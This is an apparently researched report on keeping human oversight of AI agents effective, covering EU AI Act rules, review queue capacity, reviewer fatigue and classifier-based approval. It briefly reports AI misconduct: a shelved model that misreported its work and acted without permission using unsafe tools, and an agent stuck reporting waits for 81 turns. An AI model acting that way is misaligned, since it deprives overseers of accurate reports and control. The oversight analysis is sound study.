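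Ballard Spahr, another law firm, notes that a manufacturer with such a plan doesn't need to file a new application for each covered change. The manufacturer must still validate each update by the method in the plan, and it can still require one of its own staff to approve the release. A company can therefore keep its own batch approval even when a regulator has approved the changes in advance.

The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk AI systems. These systems must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, changes to a system that continues to learn after release don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The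 European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote a different paragraph of Article 43 and left this exception in place.

The exception fits an oracle better if it retrains itself on new cases than if an agent edits its block list. However, a small edit to the list may not be a substantial modification anyway.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable the people responsible for oversight, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

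- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every output, and it contains no rule about who signs a software update. Its rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. Before a deployer acts on such an identification, at least two competent people must verify it separately. That requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

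Signing batches would therefore not satisfy Article 14 if the hospital's assistant counted as high-risk. A safety officer who sees only batches can't override a single reply, so staff would also need access to live messages and a way to stop the assistant. Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An officer who needs a manager's permission to refuse a release arguably lacks that authority.

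None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The 2026 amendment postponed them because technical standards and national arrangements for assessment were late. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, as National Law Review summarises. The duties for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, now start on 2 August 2028.

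A system already in use on the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Private operators of older systems therefore have a reason to patch them instead of redesigning them, even though many small patches can together change a system's behaviour as much as a redesign.

### Meta's automated approvals

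Meta planned in 2025 to automate up to 90 per cent of the risk assessments in its release reviews, according to internal documents that NPR obtained. These assessments check whether new features might violate privacy, harm minors or spread misinformation. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reports that people had carried out almost all of them until then. The automated system would approve most updates to algorithms, new safety features and changes to how users share content.

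Risk assessors used to have to approve an update before it could reach Meta's billions of users. The Public's Radio reports that the engineers who build a product now judge its risks themselves. People still review some projects, including ones with new kinds of risk, but the product team decides whether to request that review.

There is a reasonable case for automating most risk assessments. Most updates are probably routine, and TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec* (2025) reports that the aim is faster launches. If Meta kept all its reviewers and sent them only a tenth of the projects, they could spend ten times as long on each. But the former executive quoted in the headline warned that the change would create higher risks. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, objects that a risk assessment requires expertise from several disciplines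 and an understanding of who will use the product and whom it will affect.

The weakest point is that the product team decides whether anyone else examines its work. Giving reviewers ten times as long for each project doesn't help if the risky projects never reach them. The hospital equivalent would be a refinement agent that classes its own batches as low-risk. The hospital could avoid this problem, and still automate just as many approvals, by having the safety officer set the risk classes. Clinicians would also read a random sample of the batches that went live automatically.

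Meta's plan exempted the European Union because of its stricter legal requirements, according to heise online's *Internal documents*. This suggests that law can keep people in a release process when a company would otherwise remove them. The reports and criticisms don't compare harms before and after the change, so they don't show whether automated approval let more harmful features through.

### A release that OpenAI refused

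OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). The model was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help, and it had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness".

*OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint, reports that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done. It also continued with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and getting it to persist when a task becomes difficult.

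An overall score might have hidden both declines, because the model had improved in other ways. The hospital's approver faces the same problem with patches. Suppose a batch reduces unsupported advice from 50 replies a week to 10 but increases missed urgent symptoms from one to four. Total breaches fall from 51 to 14, yet the approver should probably refuse the batch. Comparing the old and new versions on each severe norm separately makes the reason for refusing easier to see and defend.

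The press accounts don't give test scores or a figure for the standard the model failed to meet, so outsiders can't tell how close the decision was. The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where the company has often launched products. Refusing the release then presumably hurt the company, which suggests that the safety results substantially influenced the decision.

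Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which covers the most serious risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees these decisions. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) writes that this committee, which belongs to OpenAI's nonprofit, "supposedly" has an effective right to halt a release. The accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra don't identify which of these bodies, if any, made the final decision.

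Refusing a public release also does not address the risks of using a model internally. According to the article in Mint, many of the known security incidents involving OpenAI's agents came from models the company never intended to release. For those models, approval at release would have come too late or not at all.

Refusing a release leaves the earlier version in use, as happened when OpenAI shelved its model. If the hospital refuses a patch, the oracle keeps approving replies that the hospital knows to be harmful. The approver therefore needs to pair any refusal with a temporary measure, such as sending every reply of that kind to a clinician until the agent produces a better patch. If the assistant drafts 200 such replies a day, this takes two full-time reviewers.

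## Keeping human review within its capacity

Sending doubtful replies to clinicians protects patients only if the clinicians can read them in time. Their workload depends on how many replies the detector flags, and when harm is rare, most flags are false alarms.

### Why most alarms are false

Take again the system that performs a million actions a day, 100 of them harmful. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It then flags 95 harmful actions and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is real. In general, if *b* is the share of actions that are harmful, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* its false alarm rate:

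share of flags that are real = *b* × *s* ÷ (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

If each reviewer reads 100 cases a day, reading all 10,094 flags takes 101 reviewers, and each finds about one harmful action a day. A reviewer reading cases at random would find one every hundred days. The detector therefore helps each reviewer find about 100 times as many harmful actions, but the operator still needs a large review department.

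The false alarm rate affects this workload far more than the catch rate does. Raising the catch rate to 99 per cent adds four flags a day. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent removes about 9,000, and cutting it to 0.01 per cent leaves only 195 flags, which two reviewers can read. A vendor's test can easily miss the problem. On 500 harmful and 500 harmless cases, the original detector would raise 475 true flags and 5 false ones, so 99 per cent of its flags would be real.

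Agents can verify and group flagged cases before people see them. But when a person must rule on a live message, a patient is waiting for the answer.

### How long a case waits

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for enforcing rules on agents while they run, treats human review as a queue. Cases arrive at random, at an average rate of *λ* an hour. A team of *c* reviewers shares one queue, and each reviewer finishes *μ* cases an hour on average. The load *ρ* is *λ* ÷ (*c* × *μ*), and the average wait before a review starts is:

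average wait = *P* ÷ (*c* × *μ* − *λ*)

Here *P* is the chance that a new case finds every reviewer busy. It comes from the Erlang-C formula, a standard result in queueing theory. With *a* = *λ* ÷ *μ*:

*B* = (*a*^*c* ÷ *c*!) ÷ (1 − *ρ*)

*P* = *B* ÷ (*B* + the sum of *a*^*k* ÷ *k*! for *k* from 0 to *c* − 1)

Suppose six reviewers each handle ten cases an hour, so the team can handle 60. If 50 cases arrive each hour, *P* is 0.59 and the average wait is 0.59 ÷ (60 − 50) of an hour, or about 3.5 minutes.

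| Arrivals an hour | Load | Average wait | Cases waiting over ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 67% | 0.9 minutes | 1% |
| 50 | 83% | 3.5 minutes | 11% |
| 55 | 92% | 9 minutes | 34% |
| 58 | 97% | 27 minutes | 65% |
| 60 | 100% | No stable wait | Rises towards 100% |

Increasing arrivals from 50 to 58 adds 16 per cent to the work but makes the wait almost eight times as long. At 60, the reviewers could keep up only if they were never idle. Because cases arrive unevenly, reviewers sometimes have nothing to read and can't make up the lost time later, so the backlog keeps growing.

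When the six specialists share one queue, the average wait at 50 arrivals an hour is 3.5 minutes. It would be 30 minutes if each case had to go to a particular specialist, with a separate queue for each. A hospital that sends children's cases only to its paediatrician therefore needs more spare capacity than you would expect from the team's total capacity.

Real waits will often be longer than the formula predicts, because it assumes that cases arrive independently. One faulty update to the assistant can produce hundreds of similar flags within an hour.

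### Reviewing while an action can still be undone

Besanson defines a *reversibility window* as the time within which people can undo an action without compounding its cost. If the average wait for review is longer than this window, review is too slow to count as effective oversight, even though a person is formally in the loop. In one of Besanson's examples, a company's purchasing agent needs a manager's approval for any order of €50,000 or more. The software holds the order for up to 600 seconds and denies it if no manager decides by then.

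An operator should limit the share of cases that miss the window, because the average wait can fall inside the window even when some cases miss it. At 50 arrivals an hour, the average wait is 3.5 minutes, but 11 per cent of cases wait more than ten minutes before anyone opens them, and the review itself takes another six minutes on average. Denying late cases would remove them from the queue and shorten the wait for the rest.

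When review is too slow, Besanson suggests adding reviewers, tightening the escalation rule, blocking the whole class of actions, or denying by default. Tightening the rule is an odd remedy because, as Besanson also points out, it sends more cases to the queue. It helps only if the system then escalates cases earlier, when reviewers have more time left.

The default matters most when the team is overloaded. If the software allowed every order not reviewed in time, the approval rule would stop working on the busiest days. Denying those orders by default preserves the rule but also blocks good orders. If 90 orders arrive each hour and the team can review 60, at least 30 an hour are denied without review. For a purchasing department this is mostly an inconvenience, but a hospital would have to send its standard message in place of each withheld reply.

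Windows also differ between actions. Staff can cancel a wrongly booked appointment until shortly before it takes place, so a reviewer can check it after the assistant has booked it. Nobody can take back advice that a patient has already followed, so the software has to hold the message for review before sending it. Reviewers can avoid some late decisions by starting with the cases whose windows close soonest.

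### What one more case costs

The cost rule for thresholds gives each review a fixed cost, but in a busy queue each review also delays the cases behind it. For the team of six, one more case an hour adds about six minutes of total waiting across all cases when 40 cases arrive an hour, 36 minutes when 50 arrive, and about 30 hours when 58 arrive. The review itself takes six minutes at all three rates. At 58 arrivals an hour, a seventh reviewer would cut the average wait from 27 minutes to under three.

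Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, build this cost into the decision to escalate. In their model, each task arrives with a risk score, and the AI switches at random between a stable state and one or more degraded states, in which the same score means a larger expected loss. They call this reliability drift. The software escalates a task when:

expected loss from automating it ≥ cost of the review + cost of lengthening the queue

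The best policy sends a task to human review when its risk score exceeds a threshold. The threshold rises as the backlog grows, so people see only the riskier tasks. It falls during drift if the extra risk of automating a task outweighs the extra congestion that drift causes.

Wang and Rachev also prove that adjusting the threshold has limits. Suppose safety requires the hospital to escalate 1,000 replies a day in normal times and 3,000 during drift, and drift affects five days in every 25. The average is then 1,400 a day, which takes at least 14 reviewers to handle. A team of 12 must either let unsafe replies through or accept an ever-growing backlog.

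A team of 15 can handle the average caseload but falls behind during drift. After five bad days the backlog reaches 7,500 cases, so a new case waits five days for review, and the team needs another 15 days to clear the backlog. A system that is stable in the long run can therefore still miss every reversibility window for weeks.

Wang and Rachev's simulation is less convincing than their proofs, because it doesn't show that a moving threshold beats a well-chosen fixed one. Ten tasks a minute arrive for five reviewers, and the policy that responds to both backlog and drift has a cost of 26.05, compared with 27.00 for a policy that ignores drift and 58.37 for a fixed threshold. But that fixed threshold left the reviewers almost idle, with an average of 0.22 tasks waiting or under review. With the printed risk scores and costs, a fixed threshold of 0.3 would have a cost of about 23 a minute,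 which is lower than that of the policy presented as optimal. The paper also gives the team's capacity as 7.5 tasks a minute, although five reviewers completing 1.2 each would handle only 6.

A threshold that rises with the backlog also lets riskier replies go out unread on busy days. Wang and Rachev limit this with a maximum threshold for each state of the AI. A hospital committee could set that maximum and let the software adjust the threshold below it. If the queue is still too long at the maximum, the hospital has to add reviewers or accept fewer tasks. Wang and Rachev assume that reviewers make no mistakes and that the software detects when drift has begun, but a hospital may discover drift only after harmful replies have gone out.

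Reviewer time also limits how many agents are worth running. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) simulated teams of developers and agents in 432 scenarios. Most types of agent needed some supervision from developers, and an agent's capability affected total cost more than its price did, partly because capable agents needed less supervision. Teams with highly capable agents were usually cheaper than all-human teams, while weak agents gave no consistent advantage. At realistic development speeds, the cheapest teams still spent more on developers than on agents. These results depend on assumed rates of error and supervision, but they suggest that a cheap agent may not save money if people have to watch it closely.

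### Faster work and longer waits

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) show in *Queue & AI* that giving reviewers AI assistance can shorten the average task but lengthen the wait in the queue. Their model treats the team as a single server. Without AI, a task takes an hour on average and the time varies little. With AI, a person spends half an hour checking a draft, but 15 per cent of drafts contain an error that the check misses, and each of these later takes more than two hours to repair. The average falls to 0.85 hours, but the times vary much more.

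Waiting time depends on this variation because one very long task delays everything behind it. If *m* is the average time per task, *q* the average of the squared times, and the team supplies one hour of work per hour:

average wait = *λ* × *q* ÷ (2 × (1 − *λ* × *m*))

AI assistance lowers *m* from 1 to 0.85 but raises *q* from 1.10 to about 1.63.

| Tasks an hour | Wait without AI | Wait with AI |
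|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 33 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 0.76 | 1.7 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 0.90 | 5.0 hours | 3.1 hours |

Below about 0.76 tasks an hour, the AI saves work but makes tasks wait longer. Above that rate, the team is close to overload, and the lower average work per task matters more than the variation between tasks. A hospital that gives its reviewers agent-written summaries should therefore record the time they spend on later corrections as well as the time they spend reading.

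AI can also bring an overloaded queue back within the team's capacity, but only if checking and repair together take less time than doing the task by hand, and only if the team uses AI for enough tasks. In the same example, if 1.1 tasks arrive an hour, the team has to use AI for at least 61 per cent of them to keep up. At 1.2 tasks an hour, the team is overloaded even if it uses AI for every task.

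Bartolucci and Vivo also ask how carefully a reviewer should check when other work is waiting. Checking a draft is worthwhile if its chance of error exceeds:

cost of delaying other work ÷ (effectiveness of checking × loss from a missed error)

Congestion raises this threshold. In one example, risky drafts become more common, the extra work lengthens the queue, and the threshold rises from about 11 to 33 per cent. Reviewers then skip drafts they would have checked before, just when more drafts contain errors. The model assumes perfectly rational reviewers, so this happens even without carelessness or fatigue, and fatigue would add to it. The calculation minimises total cost, including the cost of delay. A hospital that finds the resulting risk unacceptable has to set a minimum level of checking and provide the staff for it.

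None of these figures come from a real workplace, so they show only that the effect is possible. The organisation has to check its own records to find out whether it occurs there.

### When nobody answers

An escalated case may also wait because the responsible person is in surgery or asleep. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2001) pointed out that an agent waiting for a person can disrupt everyone who depends on it. Their longer account, *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011), describes how their team of software assistants rescheduled meetings, found presenters and ordered lunch for a research group at the University of Southern California.

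At first, an assistant that had learned to leave a decision to its user waited indefinitely for an answer. When no answer came, colleagues who had gathered for meetings wasted their time. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided for itself. One assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give. A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

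Agents can still get stuck waiting for a reply that will never come. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague where some code was. It asked the wrong person, then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply, until the run ended.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice between asking and acting with a planned sequence. An agent might ask the user, wait for a set time, postpone the meeting to gain time, ask again, and only then decide. To compare sequences, the agent takes the expected quality of the decision at each moment, subtracts the harm done by waiting until then, and weights the result by the chance that the answer comes at that moment.

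Suppose a clinician's decision about a reply is worth 100 points and the assistant's own decision is worth 60, and each minute of delay subtracts 1 point. There is a 70 per cent chance that the clinician answers within ten minutes, in which case the average wait is five minutes. Otherwise the clinician is away for four hours. The assistant can also send a holding message that tells the patient when to expect an answer and which symptoms need emergency care. Sending it subtracts 5 points but reduces the penalty for further delay to 0.1 points a minute.

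| Plan | Clinician answers (70%) | Clinician is away (30%) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant decides at once | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wait as long as it takes | 95 | −140 | 24.5 |
| Wait ten minutes, then the assistant decides | 95 | 50 | 81.5 |
| Wait ten minutes, send the holding message, keep waiting | 95 | 62 | 85.1 |

The holding message does best here because it makes waiting safer, and the clinician still makes the decision. If the assistant's own decision could kill the patient, the hospital should forbid that option, however good its average outcome. Scerri and colleagues added such constraints after users asked for them. Their system then made thousands of decisions over several months, which they report were consistently sensible.

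Modern agents can do more damage than a meeting scheduler. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends that plans for handing over control account for whether an action is reversible, what the agent has permission to do, and whether a person is available. To follow this advice, a hospital would need to keep a rota so that its software can plan around staff absences.

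### Choosing the cases that need a person

If an agent's confidence is a good guide to its mistakes, people can review fewer cases without lowering the overall standard. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a Scale AI study, compared 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits. In one audit, the agent has to determine whether an intensive-care patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It searches the patient's record, gives a verdict and states its confidence. The software accepts confident verdicts and sends the rest to a person.

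The headline comparison is between GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were right almost equally often when working alone.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to a person | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated accuracy with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lower limit of that estimate | 79.7% | 82.6% |
| Reviewer accuracy needed to pass | 80.5% | 67.7% |

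For both systems, the target was 95 per cent confidence that at least 76 per cent of final verdicts were correct. To meet it on 1,000 audits a day, GPT-5.4 needs 392 human reviews and Sonnet 5 needs 296, or about four and three reviewers respectively if each handles 100 cases a day. Sonnet 5 needs fewer because its confidence more reliably separates right answers from wrong ones. Its final verdicts were also more accurate, even with less review.

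No clinician reviewed any of these cases for the comparison. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that people would decide 90 per cent of them correctly. The combined accuracy is:

share accepted × accuracy on accepted cases + share reviewed × reviewer accuracy

For Sonnet 5, that is 0.704 × 0.838 + 0.296 × 0.90, or 85.6 per cent. If reviewers were right only 75 per cent of the time, Sonnet 5 would still pass the test and GPT-5.4 would fail. Assuming 90 per cent reviewer accuracy also caps the whole system at 90 per cent. At a target of 85 per cent, which many hospitals would still consider too low, every system had to send more than 90 per cent of its cases to people, so agents saved hardly any review.

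The share of cases reviewed at any single target is also a rough measure. Qwen-3.7-Plus was as accurate as MiniMax-M3 and ranked its own answers better than MiniMax-M3 did, yet it needed human review for 61.9 per cent of cases, against 33.9 per cent for MiniMax-M3. An agent's stated confidence takes only a limited number of values, and the lowest threshold that met Qwen's target overshot it by a wide margin. Gemini-3.1-Pro gave only five levels of confidence, and the only threshold that worked sent every case to a person.

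Chatrath and colleagues chose each threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half. They aimed five percentage points above the target, because thresholds that just meet a target on old cases often miss it on new ones. Across a range of targets, 95 per cent of the policies met the target in testing with this margin and 46 per cent without it. A hospital that picks a threshold that just meets its target on last month's data should also expect to miss that target often on new cases.

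### Load that keeps growing

A team with enough reviewers today may not have enough next year. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that most remedies only postpone the shortage. If *V* is the number of items, *L* the review time each needs and *C* the reviewer time available, proper review requires *V* × *L* ≤ *C*. Suppose the load on the left grows by a fraction *g* each year and capacity stays the same. Overload then begins after:

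years to overload = ln(capacity ÷ current load) ÷ ln(1 + *g*)

If cases grow by 30 per cent a year, a team with 50 per cent spare capacity becomes overloaded after about 1.5 years. If the hospital also adds staff equal to a fifth of the original team each year, overload begins after about 3.6 years. Steady hiring only delays overload because the yearly increase in cases keeps growing while the number of new staff stays the same.

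The table applies Naito's reasoning to the usual remedies, assuming that the operator makes each change once.

| Remedy | Example | Time gained at 30% growth | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batching | Review five similar cases as one | 6.1 years | An unusual case in the batch goes unread |
| Sampling | Read half the flagged cases | 2.6 years | Half the flagged failures go unread |
| Better detector | Cut false alarms from 1% to 0.1% | 8.5 years | Real alarms keep growing |
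| Higher threshold | Raise the cut-off from 2% to 5% | 2.6 years | Harmful replies sent rise from 9 to 24 a day in the earlier example |
| Hard block | Block a class that makes up a fifth of the queue | 0.9 years | Good actions in that class stop too |
| More staff | Double the team | 2.6 years | Wages double |
| Slower deployment | Cut growth from 30% to 10% | Remaining time grows 2.8-fold | Fewer people benefit from the system |

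The argument is sound for changes made once. It also applies to a pause in deployment, since a six-month pause postpones overload by six months if growth then resumes at the old rate. But several of these remedies can slow growth if the operator keeps applying them. Hiring 30 per cent more reviewers every year matches 30 per cent growth, as Naito acknowledges, though few hospitals could do this for long. Cutting a detector's false alarm rate by a quarter every year also offsets that growth, until real failures make up most of the queue.

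Whether sampling keeps the review workload steady depends on how the operator sets the sample size. If reviewers read 1 per cent of cases, their work increases with volume, whereas a fixed sample of 300 cases a day keeps it constant. But if they find no failures in those 300, there could still be twice as many missed failures among 20,000 cases as among 10,000. To keep that possible number constant, the operator has to increase the sample as volume grows.

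Batching could do the most to slow the growth of review work as volume rises. In the fuzzing study, further crashes from the same bugs would have needed no new repairs. Likewise, a hospital can handle twice as many messages with little extra review if its new failures mostly belong to known families. Batching would save little work on failures as varied as those Huang and colleagues grouped. Naito's argument applies most strongly where a person must judge every item, as in the Flywheel's high-risk mode.

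Naito writes about institutions that anyone can send work to, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. The surge shows how quickly a queue can fill, though one month doesn't establish a growth rate. Overload can also stay hidden. Naito cites evidence that patent examiners with less time per application search less and grant more patents, and that these patents are less valid on average.

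Naito proposes capping the review time spent in each period and making people who submit unusually many or complex items wait longer. The cap protects reviewers but not the people in the queue. If demand grows by 30 per cent a year and capacity stays fixed, a team that is full today could review only 27 per cent of demand in five years. In simulations with assumed growth rates, the design postponed overload by a median of three years more than strengthening review alone, but it lost this advantage in most runs if its effect wore off within about six years.

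Unlike a patent office, a hospital can control how many cases reach its reviewers, because it decides how many clinics use its assistant. Naito therefore excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff from the argument. If each clinic escalates five cases an hour to the team of six reviewers, ten clinics produce 50 cases an hour, with an average wait of 3.5 minutes. Adding an eleventh clinic raises the wait to about nine minutes. If the hospital hires a seventh reviewer before adding that clinic, the wait with eleven clinics is under two minutes.

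## How well people review what agents send them

Calculations about review queues often assume that reviewers decide every case correctly, or assume a success rate, such as the 90 per cent that Chatrath and colleagues used. Measured rates are often much lower. Most of the evidence comes from programmers and software testers, who already approve agents' actions routinely, so the exact figures may not apply to clinicians.

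### How developers oversee agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits before an agent started, planned the task with it and reviewed the result, but they rarely watched it work. Many split tasks into small pieces so that they could check each result.

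Checking the code afterwards was hard because the developers had not written it. One of them spent a long time working out how to change a font size. They also had to restart the review after corrections, since the agent might have altered something else while making them.

To save time, developers assumed that an agent had followed its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. A safety officer who approves a governance batch after reading its summary and regression results makes the same two assumptions. Developers did review more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read every line of code that other teams depended on, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

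In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked how people decide whether to let an agent run a command, change a file or open data. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them and 21 per cent approved by default (some gave more than one answer). About a third said they had become less careful over time. Most still looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

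People probably overstate their care in a survey like this, and they may also overstate their understanding. While 73 per cent believed they fully understood what their agents did, almost half of the people interviewed at length described only partial understanding or none.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of requests for individual actions. Most of the commands are safe and a careful reader would approve them too, so the high rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

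Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study to find out whether people were reading an agent's requests. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

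Anthropic published these results to support replacing human approval with the classifier. The testers worked in a test environment and had no project of their own to lose, so they had less reason to be careful than an ordinary user. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, and a classifier can block more of those by blocking more commands of every kind.

The testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943 dangerous commands (89.6 per cent), compared with 937 (89.0 per cent) for the classifier alone. A hospital that adds an inattentive reviewer after its oracle could gain just as little.

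People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. The same users who approve nearly every action reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents, although they may do so because they prefer another approach, not because they see a danger. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites a related finding that experienced users turn on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often. An operator therefore can't measure oversight by counting approvals.

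### Missing faults with high confidence

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible test in two, and was wrong but passed the tests in the other two (a silent defect). The researchers had told the participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

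Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. For 34 of the 43 they did not fix (79 per cent), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident in faulty work as in corrected work, so asking reviewers how sure they were would not have identified the mistakes.

Few of these failures came from doing nothing. The table shows how far each attempt got.

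| What the participant did | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the example provided | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible fault, but not the one present | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the fault | 28 |

One task was to calculate a customer's balance, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero. Rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its work would not reveal it.

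Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. On the tasks where they fixed it, they also spent more of the time not typing, presumably because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably separate good reviews from bad ones. A very short review is therefore a useful warning, but an operator who rewarded clicks and keystrokes would encourage the wrong behaviour.

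Programming skill was associated with better results. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though these groups had only six and seven members. Experience with AI agents was not associated with better results. The average depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted, since participants fixed 8 per cent of them in the hardest task and 75 per cent in the easiest.

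### Why reviewers miss faults

Automation bias can lead people to accept a wrong recommendation or overlook a problem that the system did not flag. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls these errors of commission and omission. A clinician makes an error of commission by approving a bad reply because the oracle scored it as safe, and an error of omission by missing that a reply ignores chest pain when no agent has flagged the problem.

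The bias gets worse when correcting an error takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. If a hospital's system required one click to approve but a written explanation to reject, it would encourage approval.

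When faults are rare, reviewers have little reason to keep looking. In the earlier example of a detector with a 1 per cent false alarm rate, fewer than one flag in a hundred was real. A reviewer who dismissed every flag would be right over 99 per cent of the time and might not hear about the mistakes for months. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed about everyday AI use described checking the system at first, then stopping once it seemed to be doing a good job.

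Their experiment suggests this can happen quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people saw the second sequence, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Repeated approval also becomes a habit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Unlike ordinary tiredness, it can affect people who are rested. The testers in Anthropic's experiment missed more than four in five dangerous commands even early in their sessions, so breaks alone would not have solved the problem.

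Over months or years, reviewers can also lose the skill they need. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). As a system takes over more of a job, the people operating it get less practice and know less about the current situation, but they still have to step in when something unusual happens. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply the idea to agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. A clinician who no longer writes replies to patients may lose the sense of what a good reply contains, and a newly trained clinician may never develop it.

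They also warn of a feedback loop. If developers train agents on people's approvals, and tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. They argue from earlier research and report no experiment on this loop.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi doubt that people will learn how far to trust agents as they did with search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Most of the experiments last an hour or two, so it remains unclear how much skill reviewers lose over several years.

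### A simulation of a tiring reviewer

If attention runs out, sending people more cases could let more harm through. Turan tests this idea in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using a list of 125 actions that a coding agent might take, 83 of which count as dangerous. An automated guard allows some actions and escalates the rest to one reviewer. With *n* the number of cases already reviewed and *C* the reviewer's capacity, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is:

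reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

The reviewer, with a capacity of 25 cases, catches all dangerous actions up to 25 cases, half of them after 50, and one in five from 65 onwards.

| Capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
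| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a reviewer capacity of 25, escalating 64 per cent of the actions lets about 35 of the 83 dangerous ones through, while escalating every action lets about 47 through. The harmless actions use up attention the reviewer needs for the dangerous ones.

No people took part in the simulation. Turan assumed the fatigue curve, which largely determines the result. Language models playing cautious, pragmatic and strict personas labelled the actions to test how much reviewers' judgements differ. They agreed only moderately, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.52. Turan alone decided which actions counted as dangerous, and 52 of those 83 merely needed a person's approval, so letting one through did not always mean serious harm.

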